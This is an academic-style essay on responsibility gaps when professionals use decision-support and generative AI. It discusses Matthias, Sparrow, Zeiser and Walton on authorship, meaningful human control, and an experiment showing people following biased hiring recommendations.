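# Decision-support and generative AI as sources of responsibility gaps for professional users

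## Responsibility gaps and tools that advise

A responsibility gap occurs when an outcome seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for it. The idea comes from debates about machines that act without waiting for a person, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Much of the AI that doctors, lawyers, judges and managers use at work operates differently. A decision-support system scores, ranks, classifies or recommends, and leaves the final decision to a person. A generative model produces text or other content that a person can adopt as their own work. The person who signs the prescription or files the brief could have refused. Whether that is enough to prevent a gap depends on what responsibility requires, and philosophers use the word in more than one sense.

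### Machines that act

Two conditions for moral responsibility recur throughout the literature. The person must have had some power over what happened (the control condition) and must have known, or been in a position to know, the relevant facts (the knowledge condition). *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) adds that ignorance or lack of power excuses only people who did not bring it on themselves. This matters especially for professionals. For example, a nurse who skipped the training on a monitor is not excused by her failure to understand it.

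*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), the paper that gave the debate its name, describes a case where control fails. A NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole before anyone could have steered around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a case where knowledge fails. Someone flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. Nothing forced them to flip it, but blaming them seems inappropriate.

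Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the lost vehicle and that society absorbs the loss, as it does with other accidents, but he does not call this a gap. He thinks people divide responsibility for ordinary machines well enough. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

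Machines that learn while in use upset this division. Matthias describes an office lift whose software adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody commanded the lift to stay away. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will shrink in the long run, but could not have predicted this delay, because the lift had altered its own parameters since leaving the factory. There is also no faulty line of code to find. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which engineers can test from outside but cannot interpret directly, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. For Matthias, the responsibility gap consists of cases like this one, where no person had enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it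 did.

Matthias distinguishes the missed meeting from a simple accident such as the vehicle in the hole. People rely more and more on machines in which such errors are a regular feature, and he thinks the old practice of dismissing accidents as bad luck was not made for this. Some of those who deny that gaps exist reply that such errors wrong nobody if everyone has agreed to tolerate their rate.

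His argument also depends partly on systems that learn during use. A diagnostic model whose weights stay fixed after training does not change its behaviour in use, and its maker can measure its error rate before selling it. But a fixed network is no easier to interpret than a changing one. Lang and colleagues stress this opacity in medicine, where users can know how accurate a model is without being able to explain how it reached a particular conclusion. In that setting, the argument for a responsibility gap depends mainly on the knowledge condition.

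In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial for a war crime when an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with no malfunction and no confusion in its orders. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the system's limits, and in any case they could neither predict nor control what an autonomous machine would choose. Sparrow likens them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer knowingly took a risk, as an officer does when ordering long-range artillery fire, but an artillery officer picks the target and the officer who sends the aircraft does not. Putting the machine on trial makes no sense unless it can suffer from a punishment. Sparrow finds the nearest human parallel in child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

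He holds that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. This conclusion applies to machines far more independent than any in service in 2007. He accepts the comparison with artillery for the weapons in use at that time.

### Leaving the last word to a person

Matthias and Sparrow both saw that a human decision-maker might close the gap, but neither spent long on it. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. In a footnote, he dismisses as trivial the suggestion that an expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He says the program is for places where no senior pathologist is available, and that nobody would need it if one were. That last claim is less plausible now, because decision-support systems are for people who already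 have the expertise. Zeiser (2024) observes in *Owning Decisions* that most AI now works this way, with a person who formally decides.

Sparrow granted that requiring human approval of every lethal strike would avoid his problem for some time, though he expected the pace of air combat to eventually force humans out of the decision. He also described a case without a robot, in which a fighter pilot decides whether to fire by looking at a display. Software has turned radar and other sensor data into moving icons, each marked as friend or foe, with an estimate of its threat and likely course. Sparrow left open whether the pilot is still responsible if the display was wrong.

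In the pilot's case, unlike the lift maker's, there was a decision and everyone knows who made it. The pilot also has control, if control means the power to reject, change or stop what a system proposes. But it is doubtful that the pilot meets the knowledge condition. Matthias remarks that nobody can supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over its operator, and a pilot at that speed has nothing better than the display to go on. A doctor with an hour to spare and the patient in the room is much better placed to judge a system's advice, so how far the knowledge condition fails will depend on the job as well as the software.

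Responsibility also depends on what kind of output the software gives. Zeiser distinguishes descriptive tools from prescriptive ones. A descriptive tool may classify a mole as potentially cancerous, which leaves open whether to remove it, monitor it or do nothing. A prescriptive tool recommends a course of action. One of Zeiser's examples is a neural network that estimates, for a breast cancer patient, how likely other physicians would have been to choose each available therapy, and the doctor can read these probabilities as recommendation scores. Such a score reflects a judgment about what the treatment is for and how much its side effects should count.

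Those settled matters make up what can be called the evaluative frame: the aims, measures, weightings and thresholds that make an output count as good or bad. Descriptive tools have one too. Matthias's lung cancer program almost never misses a cancer, but it raises more false alarms, which bring fear and expense. Its programmer judged a false alarm to be less bad than a missed cancer. Matthias thinks the programmer was right, and most pathologists would probably agree, but a pathologist who uses the program adopts that judgement whether or not she has thought about it.

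Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, explains that predictive systems classify inputs or estimate probabilities, whereas generative ones model human-made material so closely that they can convincingly imitate human expression. People tend to treat the result as if somebody had meant it, even when they know nobody did, and Klenk worries that they will defer to it as they would to a colleague's judgement. He also reports an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that someone who writes with the help of AI is open to blame if the text goes wrong but earns less praise if it goes well.

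In practice, a risk score usually comes without reasons, so a doctor who acts on it still has to work out and write her own. When generative AI drafts a letter, the reasons are already written in a style she could pass off as hers, and the letter is ready to sign. If someone asks a year later why she chose that treatment, the file will contain reasons she may never have considered.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

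Asking whether the pilot or the doctor "is responsible" raises several questions at once. Suppose a clerk in an electronics shop refuses to replace a broken laptop because he is strict about receipts and has no patience with excuses. When the customer complains, a colleague in the complaints office reviews the refusal and upholds it, so she now owes the customer an explanation. A local newspaper reports the story, and the shop's manager, who hadn't known about it, apologises, pays for a new laptop and accepts a reprimand from head office.

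The refusal is attributable to the clerk, as philosophers put it, because it expresses his values. The colleague bears answerability, since the customer can ask her for the reasons behind the decision and she owes them. The manager bears accountability, which means that others may fairly blame her, impose a sanction or demand compensation, because running a shop includes taking responsibility for what its staff do. Zeiser, too, mentions a manager who takes the blame for an employee, to show that the right person to blame is sometimes not the person who decided. The three kinds of responsibility usually fall on the same person, as they would if the clerk owned the shop, so people don't notice the distinction.

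The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in a 1996 article, "Two Faces of Responsibility". In Levy's summary, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, attributability concerns whether an action shows who a person is and where she stands on questions of value, while accountability concerns whether it is fair to sanction her for it. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs answerability as a third conception. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability is about a person's character, answerability about their judgement, and accountability about their regard for others.

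Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, and holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her account, people are responsible for whatever reflects their own judgements about reasons, because it makes sense to demand that they justify it. She treats accountability as answerability in cases where somebody has broken an obligation, and denies that bare attributability is a form of responsibility. She also denies that the person must have thought the reasons through, or even remember them. When someone accepts a machine's suggestion out of habit, letting it pass may itself reflect a judgement about what deserves a second look, and Smith's account would then make that person answerable for the lapse. It is less clear that it would make them answerable for the aims and weightings inside the suggestion,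 which may reflect no judgement of theirs.

People can also owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver owes the family an apology and an explanation of what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes neither. Giubilini follows the philosopher Maximilian Kiener in attributing the difference to the driver's prior duty to guard against hitting people. Nobody has a similar duty to guard against breaking vases behind doors.

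Professionals mostly remain answerable for decisions they make with the help of software. A doctor has a duty of care whatever software she uses, so after a bad outcome a hospital will usually find someone who owes the patient an explanation. But Zeiser points out that a person who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the decision, and may still deserve blame for relying on it carelessly.

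### Free to refuse

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why competent people accept bad outputs. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. A driver shows this bias by following the navigation system past a "road closed" sign, or by no longer reading signs at all. Automation bias makes it harder to say whom to blame. Zeiser cites a paper by Crompton that questions whether it is appropriate to blame users for relying too much on a tool when human psychology inclines them to do so.

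But automation bias is about missed errors, and a professional who misses none could still be unable to justify part of a decision. Suppose a physician using the breast cancer network rereads the record, compares the guidelines, finds no mistake and accepts the top-scoring therapy. The score reflects a balance between the benefits of treatment and the harshness of its side effects. That balance comes from what many other doctors did with other patients, for reasons the score does not show. None of those doctors set it, and the engineers who trained the network may never have considered it. If the treatment goes badly, the hospital knows whom to question, and the physician can say that she checked the facts. But she may be unable to explain why side effects should count for as much as they did, and it would be odd to call that weighting hers.

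Zeiser, whose main example is a recruiter with a ranked shortlist, thinks that such cases lack attributability. What the professional would need can be called "authorship", meaning that they have exercised judgement over the evaluative frame and over the acceptance of the output, and that others can ask them to answer for that judgement. Authorship in this sense does not depend on who wrote the words, so a judge can be the author of an opinion drafted by a clerk, while a manager who typed every word of a report may not be its author if it was built around somebody else's target that the manager never examined. Can someone accept an output they were free to reject and still not be its author in the sense that matters for responsibility?

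## A recruiter and a ranked shortlist: the argument about authorship

Zeiser thinks they can. In his example, a recruiter named Susan works for a large company and has a great many applicants for one job. If she read every application herself, she would judge the candidates by what she values on the company's behalf. She wants a gender balance and a diverse workforce, but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. A choice based on these values is hers because it shows what kind of recruiter she is.

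Susan has no time to read every application, so she uses a tool that ranks the applicants by useful skills and recommends the promising ones. She has a good idea of how the tool works, but she cannot see exactly how it weighs work experience against education or other skills, or how gender balance and diversity affect the ranking, and she has little power to adjust either.

Zeiser says there is an attributability gap if Susan follows the ranking. Such a gap requires that the tool presuppose values that significantly affect the outcome, and that the person who decides has not endorsed those values as her own. A spelling checker also embodies choices, such as whether to use American or British spelling, but they don't affect who gets the job. If Susan had studied the ranking's criteria and agreed with them, the decision would be hers even though software did the sorting.

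Much can depend on values that nobody sees. Suppose the tool scores each applicant out of 10 for experience and for skill, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. Candidate A scores 9 for experience and 5 for skill, while Candidate B scores 5 and 8.

| Weights (experience / skill) | Candidate A | Candidate B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 5.4 + 2.0 = 7.4 | 3.0 + 3.2 = 6.2 | A |
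| 0.3 / 0.7 | 2.7 + 3.5 = 6.2 | 1.5 + 5.6 = 7.1 | B |

The candidates are the same in both rows. If *w* is the weight on experience, A's total is 5 + 4*w* and B's is 8 − 3*w*, so A comes first whenever *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Susan could check both files and find every score accurate. But if she offers the job to A, she is acting on a judgment about how much experience should count relative to ability, possibly without knowing that the ranking depended on one.

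The hidden weights might be exactly the ones Susan would have picked. Zeiser argues that a lucky match between her values and the tool's is not enough, because the decision expresses her agency only if she had some actual insight into what the tool treats as valuable. He compares this with the philosopher Robin Zheng's point about implicit bias: someone who would approve of her own bias if she found out about it differs morally from someone who would be appalled. The comparison is imperfect, because Zheng's point gives moral significance to hypothetical approval, which Susan already has if she would approve of the weights on seeing them.

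### Endorse, adjust or leave out

Zeiser proposes three ways to keep such a decision attributable to the person who takes it. The tool can show her the values built into it so that she can endorse them, let her change those values, or leave value-judgements entirely to her.

To endorse the values, Susan has to be able to find out what they are. A counterfactual explanation, which is a common technique, shows what change in the input would have changed the output. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Susan would learn that B would have overtaken A with an experience score above 7. No skill score would have been enough, since even a perfect 10 would bring B's total only to 7.0. She would then know that the tool favours experience heavily, but not why it should. Zeiser quotes a similar complaint by Ghassemi and colleagues about heat maps, which highlight the parts of a medical image that most affected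 a model's output. A doctor needs to know whether it was reasonable for those parts to matter, and a heat map doesn't show this. Zeiser would rather have tools that are simple enough to understand directly, where that is possible.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that AI explanations should take the form of reasons, like those one colleague gives another. Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who has hired people competently for years. He reads the ten best applications and puts April among his top three because she has relevant experience, great grades, a useful foreign language and time working abroad. The hiring system leaves her out of its top three without explanation. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. The system may be biased against April, who is a Black woman, or it may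 have picked up a pattern he missed, such as people with her combination of strengths soon leaving for better jobs. He cannot tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her.

Baum and colleagues focus on accountability and build on the knowledge condition. A person can be responsible for an act under one description but not under another. If Herbert follows a biased recommendation from a system he has good reason to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination. An explanation could change this by showing, for example, that the system relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode. Each looks innocent, but Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black and that the postcode is in a mostly Black neighbourhood.

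The reasons Baum and colleagues have in mind are the considerations the system actually relied on, good or bad. Iron can explain why people eat spinach, even though spinach is not a good source of it. An explanation that listed only sound reasons would hide the mistakes that Herbert needs to find. Baum and colleagues use "reason" here for any information that plays a certain role in producing the output, so they don't have to claim that the system is aware of anything.

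Baum and colleagues add that a system without explanations is either pointless or harmful to responsibility. When it agrees with Herbert, he would have made the same choice without it, and when it disagrees, he cannot tell who is right. The claim that agreement makes the system pointless is exaggerated. Susan has more applications than she can read, and a tool that always matched her judgement would still save her weeks of work. Disagreement is a real problem, though, at least where neither the person nor the system has a clearly better record. They concede that a track record can sometimes settle the matter, but point out that one is hard to establish in hiring.

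Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, goes further and holds that Herbert is not responsible in any of the three senses. The rejection doesn't reflect his values, and he cannot answer for it because he only passes on the system's verdict. This argument treats answerability as the ability to explain. If answerability instead means owing an explanation, Herbert still owes April one, even though he has none to give.

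Even if the system reports that people like April tend to leave early, Herbert must still decide whether a company should turn down an excellent applicant because other companies may want her too. Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about how those facts should affect a decision. Zeiser thinks attributability depends mainly on the second kind, since a system can have every fact right and still rest on different values from its user's.

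If Susan disagrees with the weights, she needs a way to change them. Rosalind McDougall proposed that medical tools adjust their treatment recommendations to the patient's values, and Zeiser wants decision-support tools to adjust to the values of the person deciding. He prefers tools that let users state or select their values over tools that predict those values from users' data, because predicted values are harder for users to identify and endorse. A slider between experience and skill would be enough for Susan, though somebody else would still have chosen those two criteria. She could also move the slider until the candidate she already liked came first, in which case the decision would certainly be hers, but the score would not have informed it.

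Zeiser's remaining suggestion is to use descriptive tools. In hiring, such a tool might produce a psychological profile of each candidate without recommending anyone. But its developers still have to decide which traits to measure, what counts as evidence of them, whose data to use and whether to apply a standard of fairness. Zeiser cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. The main cause was unrepresentative training data. This looks like carelessness rather than a considered judgement, but correcting it requires a judgement, because someone has to decide what a representative set of faces is.

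Zeiser argues that Susan's character is at stake in how a profile was compiled, because people also show their character in how they handle evidence, for example in how sure they want to be before they act and how careful they are not to disadvantage anyone. If Susan relies on the profile, someone else has settled some of this for her.

But this happens all the time without AI. Susan relies on degree results, which reflect an examiner's view of good work, and on references from people she has never met. Zeiser accepts that everybody depends on other people's evidence in this way. He thinks machine learning may still be different, because its developers make many value-judgements by intuition and don't record them, and he quotes a description of one such step as a "dark art". The difference is small, because a referee who calls someone "solid" doesn't record how she reached that judgement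 either.

He concludes that attributability comes in degrees. The size of the gap depends on how much the user understands and how closely the tool's values match her own, and whether the gap matters depends on the decision. For some decisions, people may only want someone to pay if things go wrong, and he thinks attributability is unnecessary for those. He leaves open which decisions these are.

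### What counts as a high performer

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, builds on Zeiser's paper, starting from almost the same office scenario but reaching a stronger conclusion. Zeiser's paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, while Walton's is a preprint that no journal has reviewed. Walton is an independent researcher who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. He discloses this, along with a provisional patent application for a system that follows some of his recommendations. He used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to search the literature and to draft and revise sections, though he says that the thesis is his and that he checked every citation against the original. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it has not been independently checked.

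In Walton's example, a firm trains a system on its past hiring records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". The system returns a ranked shortlist, and a recruiter decides whom to advance. Walton first grants that the recruiter is in control. She can override any recommendation, and the firm can say afterwards who signed off on each decision.

He then observes that the ranking depends on what "high performer" means. It could mean someone who stays for years or someone who produces a lot, and each definition would give a different shortlist. Choosing between them means deciding what the firm should want in its people, even if it looks like a technical choice of which variable to predict. As Walton tells the story, nobody made that choice. The recruiter received the definition with the tool, the firm bought it with the tool, and the records reflect past decisions made by people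 who are no longer at the firm. Even if the vendor thought hard about the label, nobody asked whether it was the right standard for this firm and this job.

His last premise is that responsibility for a decision requires somebody to have exercised judgement over its evaluative frame. If so, that requirement is not met here, even though there are plenty of people to hold responsible. Walton calls this an answerability gap.

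The name is misleading, because Walton agrees that the recruiter is answerable, in the ordinary sense, to a rejected applicant. He means that nobody performed the act that an answerable person would have to answer for. He also calls her "attributable" because the firm can trace the decision to her. Zeiser uses the term in a much stronger sense, in which the decision is not attributable to her, so Walton and Zeiser agree about the case more than it appears from their vocabulary.

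The premise about what responsibility presupposes is the most open to doubt. On Smith's account, the recruiter could be answerable simply for not questioning the ranking. Walton defends the premise mainly by arguing that blaming her would be close to scapegoating, since she did not buy the system, choose the vendor or set the target. He predicts that she will be blamed anyway, because she is the last person to handle the decision and the easiest to replace. He borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

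Many readers will agree that this is unfair to the recruiter, but the unfairness doesn't prove that there is a responsibility gap. The blame might simply belong to whoever bought the tool without asking what it measured. Walton himself thinks the failure is primarily the institution's, and he accepts Maximilian Kiener's point that such cases usually have too many responsible parties, not too few.

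What would count as authorship? Walton names five points at which somebody has to exercise judgement.

- **Ends.** Someone has to decide what the system is for, such as whether a hiring tool should predict how long people stay or how much they produce.
- **Standards.** Someone has to decide what makes an output good enough to act on. The standard has to come from outside the model, since otherwise the model would be certifying its own work.
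- **Verification.** Someone has to decide what to check, against what, and before which consequences, and has to make sure that the check happens.
- **Acceptance.** Someone has to decide that a ranking should become a rejection letter. Programmers skip this when they let a coding tool run its own commands without confirmation, a setting they call "YOLO mode".
- **Final form.** Someone has to stand behind what goes out, including consequences that they did not intend but could have foreseen.

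People can set the ends and standards once, away from the daily work, but verification, acceptance and responsibility for the final form arise with every decision. Walton's example of success is a physician whose software drafts the record of a consultation. She aims for an accurate record, by standards her profession has set. She corrects the draft against what happened in the consultation, and it enters the record only after she signs it. On Walton's account, she is the author of the record even if she wrote none of its words.

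### Whether being able to endorse is enough

Walton thinks Zeiser asks for too little. A recruiter may understand the definition of "high performer", be ready to defend it and be willing to revise it in response to a good objection, but all this describes only what she would do if asked. Walton thinks authorship requires that somebody actually faced the choice and made it. If the recruiter is ready to defend criteria she never set, Walton takes that as a sign that she inherited them.

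The weighting example helps separate the two views. In one case, Susan has read in the manual that experience counts for 0.6 and would defend this if asked. In the other, she stops before opening the shortlist, asks whether 0.6 is right for this job, considers 0.3 and keeps 0.6. The shortlist is the same either way. Walton would say that she is the author only if she stopped to decide, and this view has some merit. If she considered 0.3 and B complains, she can explain what she weighed up and why she rejected it, whereas if she had only read the manual she would have to think of a reason on the spot.

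But Zeiser probably doesn't disagree. His gap opens when the user has not endorsed the tool's values, and endorsing is an act. He also rules out lucky agreement. He speaks of being able to endorse when he discusses what a tool should make possible, which is natural because a designer can give Susan the opportunity to endorse but cannot do it for her. Walton's criticism is more effective against proposals that require only the ability to endorse. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a preprint on work that people share with AI, makes one such proposal. It recommends checkpoints for decisions where a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome and respond to challenges. A well-prepared person could pass such a checkpoint without having considered the criteria before that day.

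Zeiser and Walton still disagree. Zeiser holds that a user can make the tool's values her own by understanding and accepting them, whoever chose them. Walton denies that accepting a frame from elsewhere is enough, unless someone before the user set it and was prepared to answer for it.

### Meaningful human control

Walton's larger target is a standard called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the standard before anybody had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied an account that also applies to civilian systems, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. According to this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it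 can respond to good reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot leave the house to help someone in the street fails the first condition, because he recognises a reason to act but cannot respond to it. A person who acts because of brainwashing fails the second.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the demand for responsiveness into a tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if these did. Their example for facts is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a hiring tool could find good candidates for years by favouring a single university, then underrate the first good applicant from anywhere else.

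The requirement that the process be one's own becomes a tracing condition. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open how much this person must understand. In some settings it may be enough to know how the system usually behaves, while others may require expert knowledge of how it works.

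Walton thinks his recruiter's system can meet both conditions, because the ranking follows the firm's stated reasons and would change if those reasons did, and because some people understand the system. But he says neither condition requires anyone to have considered what "high performer" ought to mean.

A defender of the framework can reply that the tracking condition already covers this, because the reasons have to be the relevant moral ones. If the firm mostly promoted men in the past, and "high performer" means someone who resembles the people it promoted, the ranking responds to prejudice. The system then fails the tracking condition, and the defender needs no separate idea of authorship to explain what is wrong. The framework's text supports this reply, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the word "relevant" makes the condition normative, and that applying it means settling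 which norms and values a system should follow. But they also say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so it is unclear how bad a target has to be before tracking fails.

Walton grants that a biased target may fail the condition, but replies that the condition only compares a system's behaviour with a set of reasons and doesn't require anyone to have worked those reasons out. He gives the example of a tool that sorts customers' support tickets by predicting which ones will escalate. Nobody disputes what escalation means, and the operators understand exactly what the tool does, so it meets both conditions on the strictest reading. But an operator who just works down the list has never decided how good a prediction must be before she acts on it, or made the ordering her own judgement.

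The example separates authorship from control, but it also makes authorship look less important. If the ordering is right and everyone accepts the definition, it is hard to say whom the operator has let down. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's framework also gives users a duty to check, as far as they can, that a system allows them to do what they ought to do. An operator who never asked how reliable the predictions are has arguably neglected this duty, so the framework gives grounds for criticising her without drawing on Walton.

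They also discuss someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin. This person knows what kind of procedure a coin toss is, chooses to rely on it and cannot blame the coin for the result. The recruiter might be in the same position, since she knowingly relies on a ranking. Walton replies that the recruiter has made her trust in the system answerable but has done nothing about the frame inside it. This reply has some force, because relying on the ranking commits her to a hidden opinion about what makes a good employee, and a coin contains no such opinion.

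Kozlovski's work suggests a better case for Walton than the support tickets. He points out that reasons often fail to settle a choice. Joseph Raz's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better than the other, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal. The choice between A and B may be like this. Good reasons might rule out a weight of 0.95 on experience and still leave both 0.6 and 0.3 acceptable. A tool with either weight could then respond to every relevant reason and so satisfy the tracking condition, even though the choice of weight would decide who gets the job.

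How much this matters depends on what happens when reasons don't settle a choice, and Kozlovski describes two views. Some philosophers think the standard of comparison is vague, and that the remedy is to pick one precise version of it arbitrarily. If they are right, little is lost when a software company picks it. Ruth Chang thinks a person can commit herself to one of the options, and that such commitments shape who she is. On her view, a fixed weight removes the choice in which a recruiter would show her character. Kozlovski presents this as an unsolved problem for meaningful human control. One solution would be to require that a person make the choice wherever reasons leave it open, and the framework would then include part of what Walton calls authorship.

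Zeiser also objects that the framework doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that these reasons need not be the operator's, and could be those of designers or legislators. Susan's tool could therefore be under meaningful human control because it tracks the values of the company's board, even though her decision would not express her own. This isn't obviously a loss, since she is hiring for the company and an applicant might prefer the company's published criteria to Susan's personal ones.

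### Inherited standards

Recruiters who use no software also inherit their ideas of merit from parents, teachers, former bosses and the culture around them, and few have examined all of those ideas. If inheriting criteria rules out authorship, it seems nobody has ever been the author of a hiring decision.

Walton replies that authorship depends on whether someone can be asked to answer for the criteria, not on originality. A person asked why she prefers experience to skill may find that she has no good reason and change her mind, and she has to answer for what she then says. A language model can also produce a different answer when pressed, but on Walton's view the question is not addressed to anyone.

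This may be a good reason to treat people and models differently, but it doesn't help with the recruiter. She can be asked about "high performer" as easily as about any criterion she absorbed from her culture. Walton's reply to the regress objection seems to distinguish people from models by the fact that a person can be asked. His argument against Zeiser sets a stricter standard, by which being ready to answer is not enough and somebody must have faced the choice. By that standard, a recruiter who has never questioned the ideas of merit she grew up with is no more an author without the software than with it.

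Walton tries to solve this problem with the idea of adoption. Although his physician did not invent the standards for medical records, she adopted them when she joined the profession that set them and answers for them. The firm, he says, never adopted a definition of merit, because it only bought a tool that happened to contain one.

The contrast is less sharp than Walton needs. Many physicians learn record-keeping by copying their seniors and never confront the standards as a choice. If joining a profession counts as adopting all its standards at once, a firm might say that it adopted the vendor's definition when it signed the contract. Walton could answer that the firm never looked at the definition, which may well be true of the firm he describes. But another firm's committee might read the specification, compare it with two alternatives and record its approval in the minutes. That would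 seem to be adoption, and it would also be hard to distinguish from the informed endorsement that Zeiser recommends. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), another preprint, describes something similar in automated operations, where an executive may have exercised the real authority earlier, by approving the objectives and thresholds.

Walton may also demand too much of ordinary institutions. A university that has never asked why its pass mark is 40 per cent has inherited a standard, and so has an office that has required a degree for every post since before any of its current staff were hired. If such institutions have answerability gaps, AI is incidental to the problem.

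The worry is harder to dismiss because Walton gives two different tests for a gap. In one passage he says that there is a gap only when nobody exercised judgement at any of the five points, and in another that it is enough for judgement to be missing at one of them. On the stricter test, a recruiter who reads an application carefully and decides to reject the recommendation has exercised judgement over acceptance, so there is no gap, even though nobody thought about "high performer". On the looser test, the university has a gap every time it marks an exam. Walton also says that authorship comes in degrees, which would allow a position in between, but like Zeiser, he does not say how much is enough.

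Walton replies that the failure is old and that the standard should stay where it is. He cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, in which a part of the space shuttle kept performing outside its tested limits and coming back intact, until people took each safe return as evidence that the limit could be ignored, though nobody ever decided to accept the risk. He thinks generative AI lets organisations adopt unexamined criteria more easily and on a larger scale, and that its finished-looking output makes this harder to notice. He expects better systems to make the problem worse, because a good record gives people a sound reason to stop checking.

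So his answer to the charge that he demands too much depends on a claim about how people behave. He supports it with research on over-reliance on older automated aids and with experiments in which people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm. Neither body of research compares recruiters using a fluent tool with recruiters using a paper form of someone else's criteria. Hiring experiments can test part of the claim, since they record how often people depart from a recommendation they are free to reject.

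## Staff who are free to override a score: hiring and insurance

Suppose two recruiters accept every recommendation their software makes for a year, so their records look the same. One could have rejected any recommendation without penalty but never exercised judgement about whether to, so she had unused control. The other would have lost her job for rejecting one, so she had only nominal control, which existed in her job description but not in practice.

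Walton's argument is about control that people have but don't use. If people at work mostly have control in name only, the problem is less about authorship than about how employers treat their staff, and the obvious remedy is for employers to stop punishing staff for disagreeing.

### Members of the public and a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people screen job applicants when a tool favours one race. They recruited paid participants in the United States through the website Prolific. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Names and club memberships indicated each candidate's race. To make the four serious candidates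 about equally good, the researchers used work histories that had received the most similar ratings from a separate group.

Participants did this four times, first without help and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set in advance. One set was even-handed, one was moderately biased, and one recommended every candidate of one race and nobody of the other. The moderate bias was based on how often three real language models had favored white candidates in a simulation. The analysis covered 1,526 decisions by 528 people. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates than non-white ones.

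| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favouring non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants favoured white candidates at almost the same rate as the tool did. When it was extreme, they favoured them slightly less than the tool did. Nobody penalised participants for disagreeing, so they had control over the decision but made little use of it.

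But the experiment also made it easy to follow the tool. With four equally good candidates and three places, participants needed a way to break the tie, and following a recommendation is a reasonable one. Kozlovski describes this kind of choice, where good reasons don't settle the decision. Each participant also saw the extreme pattern only once, and could hardly have recognised it as discrimination, which shows up only across hundreds of decisions. The results therefore show that a criterion nobody endorsed can settle close calls, but not that people would take a clearly worse candidate because a tool preferred him.

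Wilson and colleagues looked for things that might make people more independent, and had some participants take an implicit association test before screening. The test, which employers sometimes use in bias training, measures how quickly someone pairs words or pictures, in this case related to race and social status. Taking it first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by about 13 per cent, but this is only a trend because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

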